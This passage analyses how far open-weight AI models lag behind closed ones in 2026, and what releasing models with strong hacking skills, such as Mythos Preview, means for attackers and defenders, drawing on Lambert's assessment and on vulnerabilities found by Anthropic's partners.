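This is close to what happened in 2026. GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, matched the best closed models of early February on short tasks. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about four and a half months later, and it matched the best closed models of June. Open-weight models had made roughly four months of closed-model progress in about the same time, so the lag barely changed. But that progress included the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat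 that jump, but by November they had.

No open-weight model has yet solved Zero Energy, so nobody can measure the lag at that level of skill. If the lag were again four to seven months, an open-weight model would solve it between March and June 2027, counting from the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The evidence for this estimate is thin, because it rests on one earlier jump that open-weight models matched in that time.

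If the lag stays steady, defenders get the same amount of warning each time, but the tools that then reach attackers are more dangerous. The effect depends on how people use those tools, and Lambert argues that many predictions made in April were too pessimistic. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be an "actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model at that level, and more than a month after its release saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that an open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends in hacking without transforming them. After October's wave of critical flaws, Lambert largely stood by this conclusion but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead.

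GLM-5.3's release is a useful test of the April predictions, but not quite the one Lambert needs, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. In that time, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had published its weights in April, attackers would have had the model from the first day, before those vulnerabilities were found.
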